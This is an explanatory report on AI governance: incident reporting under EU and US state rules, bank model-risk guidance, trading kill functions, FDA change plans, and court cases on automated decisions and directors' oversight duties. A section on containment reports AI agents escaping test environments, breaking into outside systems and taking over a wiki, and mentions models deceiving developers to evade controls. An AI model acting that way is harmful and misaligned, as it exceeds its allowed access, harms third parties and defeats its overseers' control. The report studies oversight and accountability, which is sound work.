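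The Code of Practice turns these duties into procedures. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. A developer that signs the Code must write a framework that sets out levels of risk, criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and the safeguards needed at each level. It must also define in advance when it will run extra tests, such as after a certain amount of training or when a model gains new tools. The insurer has a similar rule, which requires it to redo its risk model before an update lets the claims model write to customers.

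Each new version of the framework needs a number, a date and a log of what changed and why. This should make it easier for the AI Office to notice if a company quietly weakens a commitment, as xAI did.

The Code also requires companies to keep relevant records before an incident occurs, because information about its causes may be scattered or overwritten by the time staff learn of it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies must keep incident reports for at least five years and records of safety and risk management for at least ten.

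Companies must also make someone responsible for each part of this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At the insurer, these would correspond roughly to the board, the head of claims, the chief risk officer and internal audit. Companies must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The chief risk officer, for example, could not do the job without access to the logs.

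An incident report must cover what happened and when, the harm and the people affected, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The developer sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

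### The Commission's questions about containment

An OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face raised the question of whether these duties cover a model that its developer never released. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports a similar case at Anthropic, in which a testing partner's faulty configuration gave Claude real internet access during security tests and Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. According to officials cited in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), both companies told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public.

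The Commission later sent both companies formal questions. According to KultureGeek, it asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. The replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the answers.

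The companies could argue that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to an internal research model that it had never released. But Article 55, as given in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*, expressly includes risks that come from a model's development. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

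A Commission official offered a middle position in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. This position covers Hugging Face. On its own, however, it would mean that a developer has no duty under the Act to contain a model properly until containment has failed. Article 55's reference to development is a better basis for requiring safeguards in advance, although it may not cover a model that the developer never intends to sell.

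The Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but it is hard to tell which, if any, applies when agents misbehave without causing demonstrable loss. TNW describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages there. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not say when. The duty to report is also weak because it depends on the developer noticing the misbehaviour, and in this case outside researchers found it.

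### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Their main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Under SB 53, these developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used only inside the company, which partly addresses a gap in the EU's rules. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A violation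 can cost up to $1 million. The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows SB 53 but shortens the general reporting deadline to 72 hours.

| Event | AI Act, high-risk systems | EU Code of Practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days | 15 days if it is a critical safety incident | 72 hours if it is a safety incident under the act |
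| Serious cybersecurity breach of a model | No separate deadline | 5 days | Same | Same |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days | Same | Same |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days | Same | Same |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 24 hours | No separate deadline assumed here |

The last entry for New York assumes that the general 72-hour limit also covers imminent dangers.

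These deadlines generally run from when the company learns of an incident. OpenAI took more than a week to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so a five-day limit that ran from the break-in would have expired before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Counting from discovery avoids this problem, but it also gives a company with poor monitoring more time. Authorities should therefore ask for the dates of both the incident and its discovery, so that they can see how long detection took.

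### What US bank supervisors expect

American banks have managed the risks of statistical models under official guidance since 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance, SR 11-7, with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, SR 26-2, 2026). It covers traditional statistical models and AI models, except generative and agentic AI, which a footnote excludes as "novel and rapidly evolving".

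A bank that retrains a simple fraud model every night can therefore use the guidance directly. If it replaces that model with an agent built on a language model, the guidance no longer applies, although the agent is harder to explain and can do more damage. Under the footnote, the bank chooses suitable controls for the agent through its own risk management.

For the models it covers, SR 26-2 describes how a bank should compare predictions with real outcomes. If a model persistently deviates beyond performance thresholds set by the bank, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it. The guidance gives no deadline for acting on a breach and sets no general expectation that a bank be able to halt a model. It does suggest limiting a model's use or monitoring it more closely if an urgent business need forces the bank to use it before validation is complete.

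"Effective challenge" means critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. These experts need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. The testers who doubted the GPT-4o update had the knowledge, but they could not stop its release. The insurer could show effective challenge by keeping a list of objections to the claims model that records who raised each one and what changed as a result. A list with no changes over several years would suggest that the critics lack influence.

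A bought model needs the same attention, even if the supplier keeps the code and data secret. The bank should learn as much as it can about how the model works, compare its outputs with outcomes, and document any adjustments. The insurer's nightly run of old claims through its rented model is a similar check.

SR 26-2 states that failure to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, but supervisors can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. Suppose a bank has set no thresholds for a lending model, and the model starts to reject applicants because of their race and continues for months. Supervisors could act on the discrimination, and the missing thresholds might help explain why it lasted so long.

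The agencies say the revision reflects 15 years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and that banks should put more effort into the models that matter more. That is sensible for a bank with hundreds of minor models. But SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, and SR 26-2 sets no interval. Since the agencies won't criticise a bank for a gap in its records alone, the bank has less reason to fix the gap before it causes harm.

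### Kill functions in algorithmic trading

The EU's trading rules are much more specific about stopping. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm, whether or not the algorithm uses AI. It combines several controls:

1. Before an order leaves, software checks it against limits on price, value and volume, and limits the number of messages the firm sends.
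2. After a preset number of repeated executions, the trading system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
3. While the system trades, both the trader in charge and an independent risk function monitor it in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that causes them.
4. In an emergency, the firm can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. The regulation calls this "kill functionality".

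The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. It can then cancel one algorithm's orders without affecting the rest. At all times, compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does.

In the Knight Capital case, losses averaged about $10 million a minute. An alert within five seconds and a full stop a minute later would have limited the total to about $11 million, assuming that losses grew evenly and that the first unwanted orders triggered the alert.

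The kill function alone would not have achieved this, because it cancels waiting orders but does not reverse completed trades or stop faulty software from sending new orders. Knight would also have needed the order limits and the automatic switch-off, and it would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought.

The insurer could adapt the design because a refusal letter, like an order, is a separate item that passes through a checkpoint before it goes out. If the insurer labels each letter with the model version and holds it for 24 hours, staff can cancel all unsent letters from a faulty version. When an assistant gives advice in a live conversation, the customer reads it before anyone can withdraw it, so limits on what the assistant may discuss would matter more.

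The regulation requires firms to assess and validate their trading systems every year, and to test and review material changes. It lets each firm set its own order limits. A firm could therefore have a working kill function but set limits so loose that nobody has a reason to use it until the damage is large.

### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and a significant change can require a new review. The maker of an AI device that improved every month could spend more time applying for permission than improving it. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one.

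The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The last column applies them to the claims model.

| Part | What it contains | Example for the claims model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the maker intends to make | Retraining on new claims of the same types, with no power to write to customers |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks | At most 12 wrong among 300 recommended refusals of old claims, then release to a tenth of the claims |
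| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together, compared with the unmodified device | Comparison of error rates with the first version, overall and for each group of customers |

The maker may release a change only if it fits the description and passes the tests in the protocol. If it fails, the maker must leave the device as it is, correct the change and test it again, or apply for a new review. A plan should not include changes that give the device a new intended use. The comparison with the unmodified device guards against the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues found in their simulations.

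When a model is updated often, the chance that a faulty version will eventually pass an approved test grows with each attempt. A version of the claims model that gets 6 per cent of its refusals wrong has about an 8 per cent chance of passing the insurer's restart test. If the insurer retrained the model every night, the fault remained, and each test used new claims, the chance of at least one faulty version passing within 14 nights would be 1 − 0.92^14, or about 69 per cent. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts. For example, one failure could block further releases until someone finds the cause.

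A plan also covers only changes that the maker can describe beforehand. It would not cover an unannounced update by the supplier of a rented model. It also would not cover drift in the patients or claims, because the software has not changed. Both need monitoring after launch.

Article 43(4) of the AI Act contains a similar rule. When a high-risk system continues to learn, changes do not count as a substantial modification, and so do not require a new conformity assessment, if the provider planned them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. But for most of the uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The insurer could therefore approve its own plan, whereas a device maker has to convince the FDA that its plan is safe. A plan broad enough to allow almost any change would defeat the purpose of the rule, and an authority might not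 see it until something had gone wrong.

### The same records under different regimes

An organisation can use many of the same records for several authorities. The table shows what each regime requires. "Code" means the EU Code of Practice together with Article 55.

| Record | AI Act, high-risk | Code | California | SR 26-2 | EU trading rules | FDA plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Test thresholds | Levels of risk | Thresholds in a published framework | Performance thresholds | Limits on orders | Pass marks for changes |
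| Record of operation | Logs, at least 6 months | Safety records, at least 10 years | No general log | Documentation, no set period | Order records, usually 5 years | Records of changes and tests |
| Proof of a working stop | Halt in a safe state | No general stop button | No general stop button | None | Kill function | A failed change stays unreleased |
| Record of changes | Plan for learning systems | Numbered versions with reasons | Changed framework with reasons | Validation suited to the changes | Review of material changes | Full plan approved in advance |
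| Incident report | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days | 24 hours to 15 days | None | Under other financial rules | Under other device rules |
| Check on the evidence | Mostly the provider itself | AI Office, and outside evaluators in many cases | Attorney general can enforce | Effective challenge inside the bank | Independent risk function and yearly validation | FDA reviews the plan |

The regimes differ most in their requirements for stopping a system. The trading rules require an immediate way to cancel orders and the AI Act requires a way to halt the system in a safe state, while SR 26-2 concentrates on correcting a model. Speed explains part of the difference, since a trading fault can cost millions in a minute and a poor credit model usually does its damage over months. But an AI agent at a bank can act as fast as a trading system, so the gap in SR 26-2 on stopping matters most for these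 agents, which it excludes.

They also differ on what counts as an incident. California counts some deceptive behaviour by a model even if no one has been harmed. The EU's definitions mostly require that harm has already occurred, which is why the German wiki is a difficult case. Early reports give authorities a chance to prevent damage but produce more false alarms. An authority that receives hundreds of reports about harmless behaviour may answer only some of them, as the students did in the alarm experiment.

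The disagreement over how long to keep records is the easiest for a company to resolve. If the insurer keeps logs only for the six-month minimum, it could delete the log of a 6 March refusal in early September, before the customer complains in October. Other laws may require it to keep the log longer, and a court may ask for it years later in a case under the EU's Product Liability Directive or about directors' duties. But data protection law forbids the insurer from keeping personal data longer than it needs them. The insurer could base the retention period on how long customers have to bring a claim, and delete the photographs and medical reports when that period ends. It could keep the thresholds, versions and stop decisions for ten years, because they contain little personal data.

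## Court records: what evidence judges have ordered and relied on

A customer who sues the insurer may obtain records that no regulator has asked for. The customer's lawyers will want to know how the claims model worked, who supervised it and what the supervisors knew, and a judge decides which documents the insurer must hand over. Judges have made few such decisions about AI so far, and several of the decisions below were made early in a case, when the judge had only allegations to consider.

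### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

One case concerns a system much like the claims model. The American health insurer UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, whose program nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient should need after a hospital stay. The program compares the patient with about six million others, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of the industry. Gene Lokken, aged 91, lost his cover for rehabilitation after about 19 days. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth let the program make decisions that belonged to doctors. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide claims.

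In *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota decided on 9 March 2026 what UnitedHealth had to disclose within 21 days. The court had dismissed several claims but kept those for breach of contract and bad faith, because UnitedHealth's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

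| Subject | What UnitedHealth had to produce | What the judge refused |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals, design, approval and use, and the names of its developers | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Oversight | The AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| Incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
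| Money | Savings that UnitedHealth expected on these claims when it bought naviHealth | The companies' general value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Documents on government investigations of AI in these claims | Internal investigations into other algorithms or AI tools |
| People | Names of the staff involved in ending cover for 300 patients, and of those who trained staff to use the tool | Names for the whole proposed class, which would run into the thousands |

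The judge refused to order disclosure of the source code because it was not relevant to the contract claims, which depend on whether doctors made the decisions. The code alone can't establish that. In a discrimination case, a court might well want the code or the training data. The insurer's disclosure duties therefore depend partly on its own promises. If its policy terms say that an experienced handler examines every claim, a log entry showing a confirmation after 50 seconds becomes important evidence, however good the model is.

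UnitedHealth argued that its AI Review Board had nothing to do with a breach of contract, but the judge found the board's documents directly relevant. The insurer can expect the same for its alarms, its waivers and the list that links "handler 17" to a name. If someone records why they dismissed an alarm, a customer's lawyer may read it. Copying in a company lawyer would not usually keep such records secret, because legal privilege protects legal advice rather than routine business records.

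The judge also ordered UnitedHealth to produce policies and training documents from January 2017 onwards, a span of more than nine years. UnitedHealth wanted to exclude everything before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict, but the judge reasoned that a change in practice at that point could support the patients' case. According to a Senate report the judge cited, UnitedHealth's refusal rate for such claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The insurer should therefore keep its refusal rates, handlers' instructions and bonus rules from before it installed the claims model, because without them it could not show that the model had left its practice unchanged.

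Incentives may turn out to be the most damaging subject. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day forecast, 1 per cent is about five hours. That left hardly any room for a doctor's judgement if the target applied to every stay. If it applied to an average, staff could still depart from the forecast for one patient by making up the difference on others.

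The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed refusals were overturned, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. People have read too much into the 90 per cent figure, the best known in the case, because it covers so few refusals. Out of 100,000 refusals, there would be 200 appeals and 180 proven errors. Nothing is known about the other 99,800, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90 per cent too high for refusals as a whole. UnitedHealth could have got a far better estimate from a blind recheck of a few hundred random refusals, whether or not the result helped its defence.

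The order of 9 March settled disclosure but did not decide whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of a class, and said the case should be ready for trial by 6 December 2027. These dates may have moved. On 1 September, the judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer, extended a deadline for experts and asked both sides to propose further extensions, according to the court's minutes (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc*, 2026).

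### Human review that is only a formality

European courts have dealt with the same issue under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can avoid this restriction by having a human make the decision, so courts have to judge whether the human really did.

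In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's closure of drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, partly because the company had not made clear how qualified the reviewers were. The court treated the closures as automated decisions and required Uber to explain them.

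If a customer brought a similar challenge against the insurer, the insurer could cite its figures on planted errors, overruled recommendations and time spent per file. Those figures could also count against it, because a handler who confirms refusals after 50 seconds and catches 14 of 20 planted errors looks rather like Uber's reviewers.

In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice widened the rule by holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A recommendation from the claims model might also count if handlers nearly always follow it.

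Customers affected by an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice held on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula alone would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

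For the insurer, such an explanation could be that the model would have recommended payment if the customer had sent a repair estimate. To check this, the insurer needs the stored version of the model that handled the claim.

### When directors are personally liable

Customers usually sue the company. Shareholders who want its directors to pay must show that the directors broke their own duties. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the relevant rule comes from the 1996 case *Caremark*. In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, McCormick (2025) describes two ways directors can break this rule. They can utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or they can have one and consciously ignore "red flags" (clear warnings of misconduct).

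Both require bad faith. The directors must have known that they were not doing their job, and even gross negligence is not enough. This standard is hard to meet, but a director who acted in bad faith can lose protection from personal liability. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that company charters routinely exempt directors from personal liability for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, which includes bad faith.

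#### Boeing and Teligent

In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 at 15,000 feet. Workers had opened it to repair rivets and not put its four bolts back. Shareholders alleged that the board had ignored dozens of red flags about manufacturing. Zurn (2026) dismissed their claims in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* on 13 August 2026.

The shareholders had filled 95 pages with reports that the board and its committees received over three years. These reports ended up helping the defence. Zurn warned against turning thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty, and agreed with the defendants that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". The alleged warnings failed for several reasons:

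- Many concerned business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, which directors may weigh as they see fit.
- Some mentioned letters from the regulator without showing that the board knew what the letters were about.
- Others concerned problems that the shareholders had not connected to the missing bolts, such as debris left inside aircraft.

"Stamping", where employees wrongly certify a manufacturing step as complete, was probably the hardest item for the defence. Boeing's management told the board's committees that the problem had stayed steady from 2021 to 2023 and that its efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. But the same reports described new training, simpler instructions and a search for causes. Zurn saw an ongoing risk that management was working on, not a warning that required the board to act.

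Teligent, a maker of generic medicines, had far fewer records of this kind. The FDA repeatedly found violations at its main site between 2016 and 2021, and the company went bankrupt. Its board had no committee for FDA compliance, and the minutes of 30 audit committee meetings do not mention it. After the first inspection, two senior officers discussed by email whether to mention it on a slide for the board, and left it out.

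| | Boeing | Teligent |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision of the main legal risk | A safety committee that met at least 23 times in two and a half years | No committee |
| What the board heard | Regular reports, with a rule for reporting serious incidents quickly | What management chose to report |
| Who sued | Shareholders, using board documents | The company's bankruptcy administrator, with access to managers' emails |
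| What the plaintiff had to show at this stage | Specific facts that made most of the board likely to be liable | A claim that could conceivably succeed |
| Result | All claims dismissed | Claims against four directors and two officers proceed |

McCormick let the claim about the missing reporting system proceed against the directors but dismissed the claim that they ignored red flags. Management decided what the board heard and how, so it was hard to infer that the directors had understood the warnings and ignored them. McCormick also allowed a claim that the two officers who had seen the FDA's letters, including the chief executive, failed to pass them on.

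Better reporting explains at most part of the difference between the cases, because the Teligent plaintiff had to meet a lower legal standard and had better access to documents. The allegations also remain unproven. Because the facts were in dispute, McCormick (2026), in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, refused in August to let the defendants seek a judgment without trial on whether they had a reporting system. They may seek one only on whether some claims were filed too late.

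Lawyers also disagree about how far the Boeing decision goes. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, emphasise that detailed records help to defend directors. Their firm represents Boeing and the directors, so they have an interest in a broad reading, though the opinion supports them on this point. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, think the judge took a narrower view of red flags than in other recent cases. They note that Boeing's board was already years into a safety overhaul and that the accident caused only minor injuries.

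#### How far these cases apply to AI

Neither case concerned AI. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, reported in May that no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI oversight, so predictions rest on analogy.

The law professor Pierluigi Matera, in *Algorithmic Oversight*, expects the standard to stay the same and the evidence to change. Directors would not have to understand machine learning, but they should know where the company relies on AI, make someone responsible for it and review its performance regularly. If an AI system used to detect misconduct misses it, the board has not consciously ignored a warning, because the board never received one.

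Matera's longer account on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, also counts signs that the monitoring itself has stopped working as red flags. Examples are model drift, a falling number of alerts, and outside complaints that do not match the system's results. The insurer already measures something similar. When handlers catch 14 planted errors instead of 18, the board learns that its safeguard has weakened, and it would find it harder to argue later that it had no warning.

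This argument seems sound, but a board with a crude alarm receives fewer warnings than one with a sensitive alarm, and so has fewer to ignore. Delaware courts would penalise a board that made no real effort to monitor a central risk, but they are unlikely to treat setting an alarm at 12 errors instead of 10 as bad faith. A company that has satisfied Caremark may therefore still have poor controls.

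It is also uncertain which AI systems need the board's attention. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* notes that Delaware's courts have given no clear test for a "mission-critical" risk. McCormick points out that the rule covers "central compliance risks", which may be a wider group. Deciding claims lawfully is central to an insurer, so a claims model would probably qualify even if the board regards it as minor software.

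The distinction between business and legal risk could matter more. If a model pays too many invalid claims, the insurer loses money, which is a business risk. If it refuses valid claims in breach of the policy terms, and the board learns of this and lets it continue, directors can't rely as easily on their freedom to take risks. The insurer should report wrongly paid and wrongly refused claims separately.

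It should also report stops and waivers to the board instead of the frequent false alarms from its 50 indicators. The board could then give each stop or waiver proper attention, and a judge could see more easily which warnings mattered.

#### Directors' duties in Germany

German law requires more of directors. Under the Stock Corporation Act, the management board must set up a monitoring system to detect early any developments that threaten the company's survival. A faulty claims model would fall under this duty only if it could threaten the insurer's survival, for example by refusing so many claims that the insurer lost its licence. Listed companies must also have an appropriate and effective internal control and risk management system.

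The act also has a business judgment rule, under which directors do not breach their duty if they could reasonably assume that they were acting on adequate information and for the good of the company. But ordinary negligence is enough for liability, and directors must prove that they took proper care. A German director may therefore lose for lack of documents, while in Delaware it is usually the plaintiff who does. In 2007, a Munich court treated the failure to document an early-warning system as a serious breach of the law in itself, and annulled the shareholders' approval of the board's work. In 2013, the same court ordered a former Siemens finance chief to pay the company €15 million over an inadequate system for preventing bribery.

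The EU's AI Act may make courts less willing to defer to directors, though no court has yet had to decide the question. *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) argues that although the act does not regulate boards directly, its expectations of oversight, traceability and advance risk assessment weaken the case for deference. A director who ignored a required log would have trouble claiming to have acted on adequate information.

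### Injuries and missing data

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products without proving negligence. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. A wrongly refused insurance claim causes a purely financial loss, so the directive would seldom help the insurer's customers. It matters much more for makers of cars, medical devices and household robots.

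An injured person often cannot prove a defect because the manufacturer holds the evidence. The directive deals with this in three steps:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The manufacturer can still try to prove the opposite.

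The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered. Those requirements could include the AI Act's logging duties. A manufacturer that kept no log may therefore have to prove that its system was sound, with no record of what the system did.

Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arose later if it came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control. The directive's preamble adds that a product substantially changed by learning counts as newly placed on the market when the change happens. A system sold in November 2026, before the new rules apply, could therefore come under them if learning later changed it substantially. Its maker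 would need dated versions of the system to show whether that had happened.

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows why lawmakers worry about withheld evidence. In 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove through a junction in Florida while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her companion. Tesla said it did not have important data from the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's computer, which showed that the car had sent a copy to Tesla soon after the collision. Tesla admitted mishandling the data but denied hiding it.

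In August 2025, a jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million to punish the company. Juries do not give reasons, so we cannot tell how much the missing data influenced the verdict, but it probably hurt Tesla that its opponents found the evidence first. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the amount may still change.

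The data on the car's computer could also have supported Tesla's argument that the driver was to blame, since the jury assigned him most of the responsibility. When a company can't find its own records, it also loses evidence that would help its case.

### Machine output as evidence

Getting a log admitted as evidence is usually easy. American federal rules allow a qualified person to certify that a computer process produces accurate records, or that a copy matches the original, for example because both have the same hash. The insurer's hash chain would help with such a certification.

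A log can prove that an insurer's claims model recommended refusing a claim at 10:42, but it is harder for the insurer to use that recommendation as proof that the claim was invalid. The insurer would be using the model much like an expert witness whom nobody can cross-examine. Under the proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, if a party offered machine output without an expert, and the output was of a kind that would normally need one, the court could admit it only if it met the standards for expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output was based on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

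The proposed rule is not in force. The federal judiciary's rules committee took public comments until 16 February 2026. A new rule also needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court and must then go before Congress, so this one could not take effect before December 2027. Critics fear it would encourage parties to use machine output without an expert. The standard would be particularly hard to meet for an adaptive system, because the insurer would need test results for the exact version that handled the claim.

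### Whether detailed logs protect or expose a company

A cautious manager might conclude from the UnitedHealth order that the insurer should write down less, and some Delaware cases support that view. McCormick recalls that the directors of Clovis, a drug company, reviewed detailed reports about a drug trial at every meeting. The court held that these reports could amount to red flags. In an earlier Boeing case, from 2021, the minutes showed that directors had discussed the first of two fatal 737 MAX crashes and decided not to investigate internally. This evidence helped the shareholders' claim survive, and the case later settled for $237.5 million.

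A record of a slow response can also be damaging. Yim and colleagues describe a 2025 decision about Regions Bank, whose board knew of an illegal practice but took a year and a half to end it. The judge could infer bad faith because the board seemed to be waiting until it found a way to replace the lost revenue.

The records in these cases contained a warning without an adequate response, whereas those in the 2026 Boeing case contained many warnings, each with some account of what management was doing. A log entry of "six errors, alert dismissed" is dangerous for the insurer. It is much easier to defend if it also includes the reason, the person responsible and the result of a later check, even if the decision turns out to have been wrong.

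Teligent's directors now face a claim that the company lacked a reporting system, so keeping fewer records would not have protected them. Staff emails would also have remained as evidence. Before one FDA inspection, a Teligent manager wrote of a production area, "We don't have enough lipstick for that pig." If a company has no formal records, the court has to rely on remarks like this.

Records can protect directors and still expose the company. Boeing's reports to its board helped the directors win, but the workers who removed the door plug had not recorded doing so, and the regulator capped Boeing's production after the accident. At the insurer, the weekly sample might clear the board of bad faith while giving every wrongly refused customer proof that the model was faulty. A lawyer defending only the directors could therefore give different advice about the same log than a lawyer defending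 the whole company.

The log also makes it cheaper to correct errors before anyone sues. Suppose the supplier's faulty update runs for four weeks, with 600 refusals a week. Without a record of the model's reasons, staff would have to re-examine all 2,400 refusals, which would take 600 hours and cost €24,000. If the log records those reasons, staff could start with the roughly 400 extra refusals for missing paperwork, which would take 100 hours and cost €4,000. The court cases can't show how often this works, because customers who receive a correction and an apology rarely sue.

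On balance, the cases support keeping detailed logs, provided someone acts on them. The insurer can still delete records on a fixed schedule, but once it expects a lawsuit, it must suspend that schedule and keep the model version and memory that handled the disputed claim. In American federal courts, if a company destroyed electronic data to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume the data was unfavourable to the company. If the loss was careless but harmed the other side, the judge can order milder remedies.
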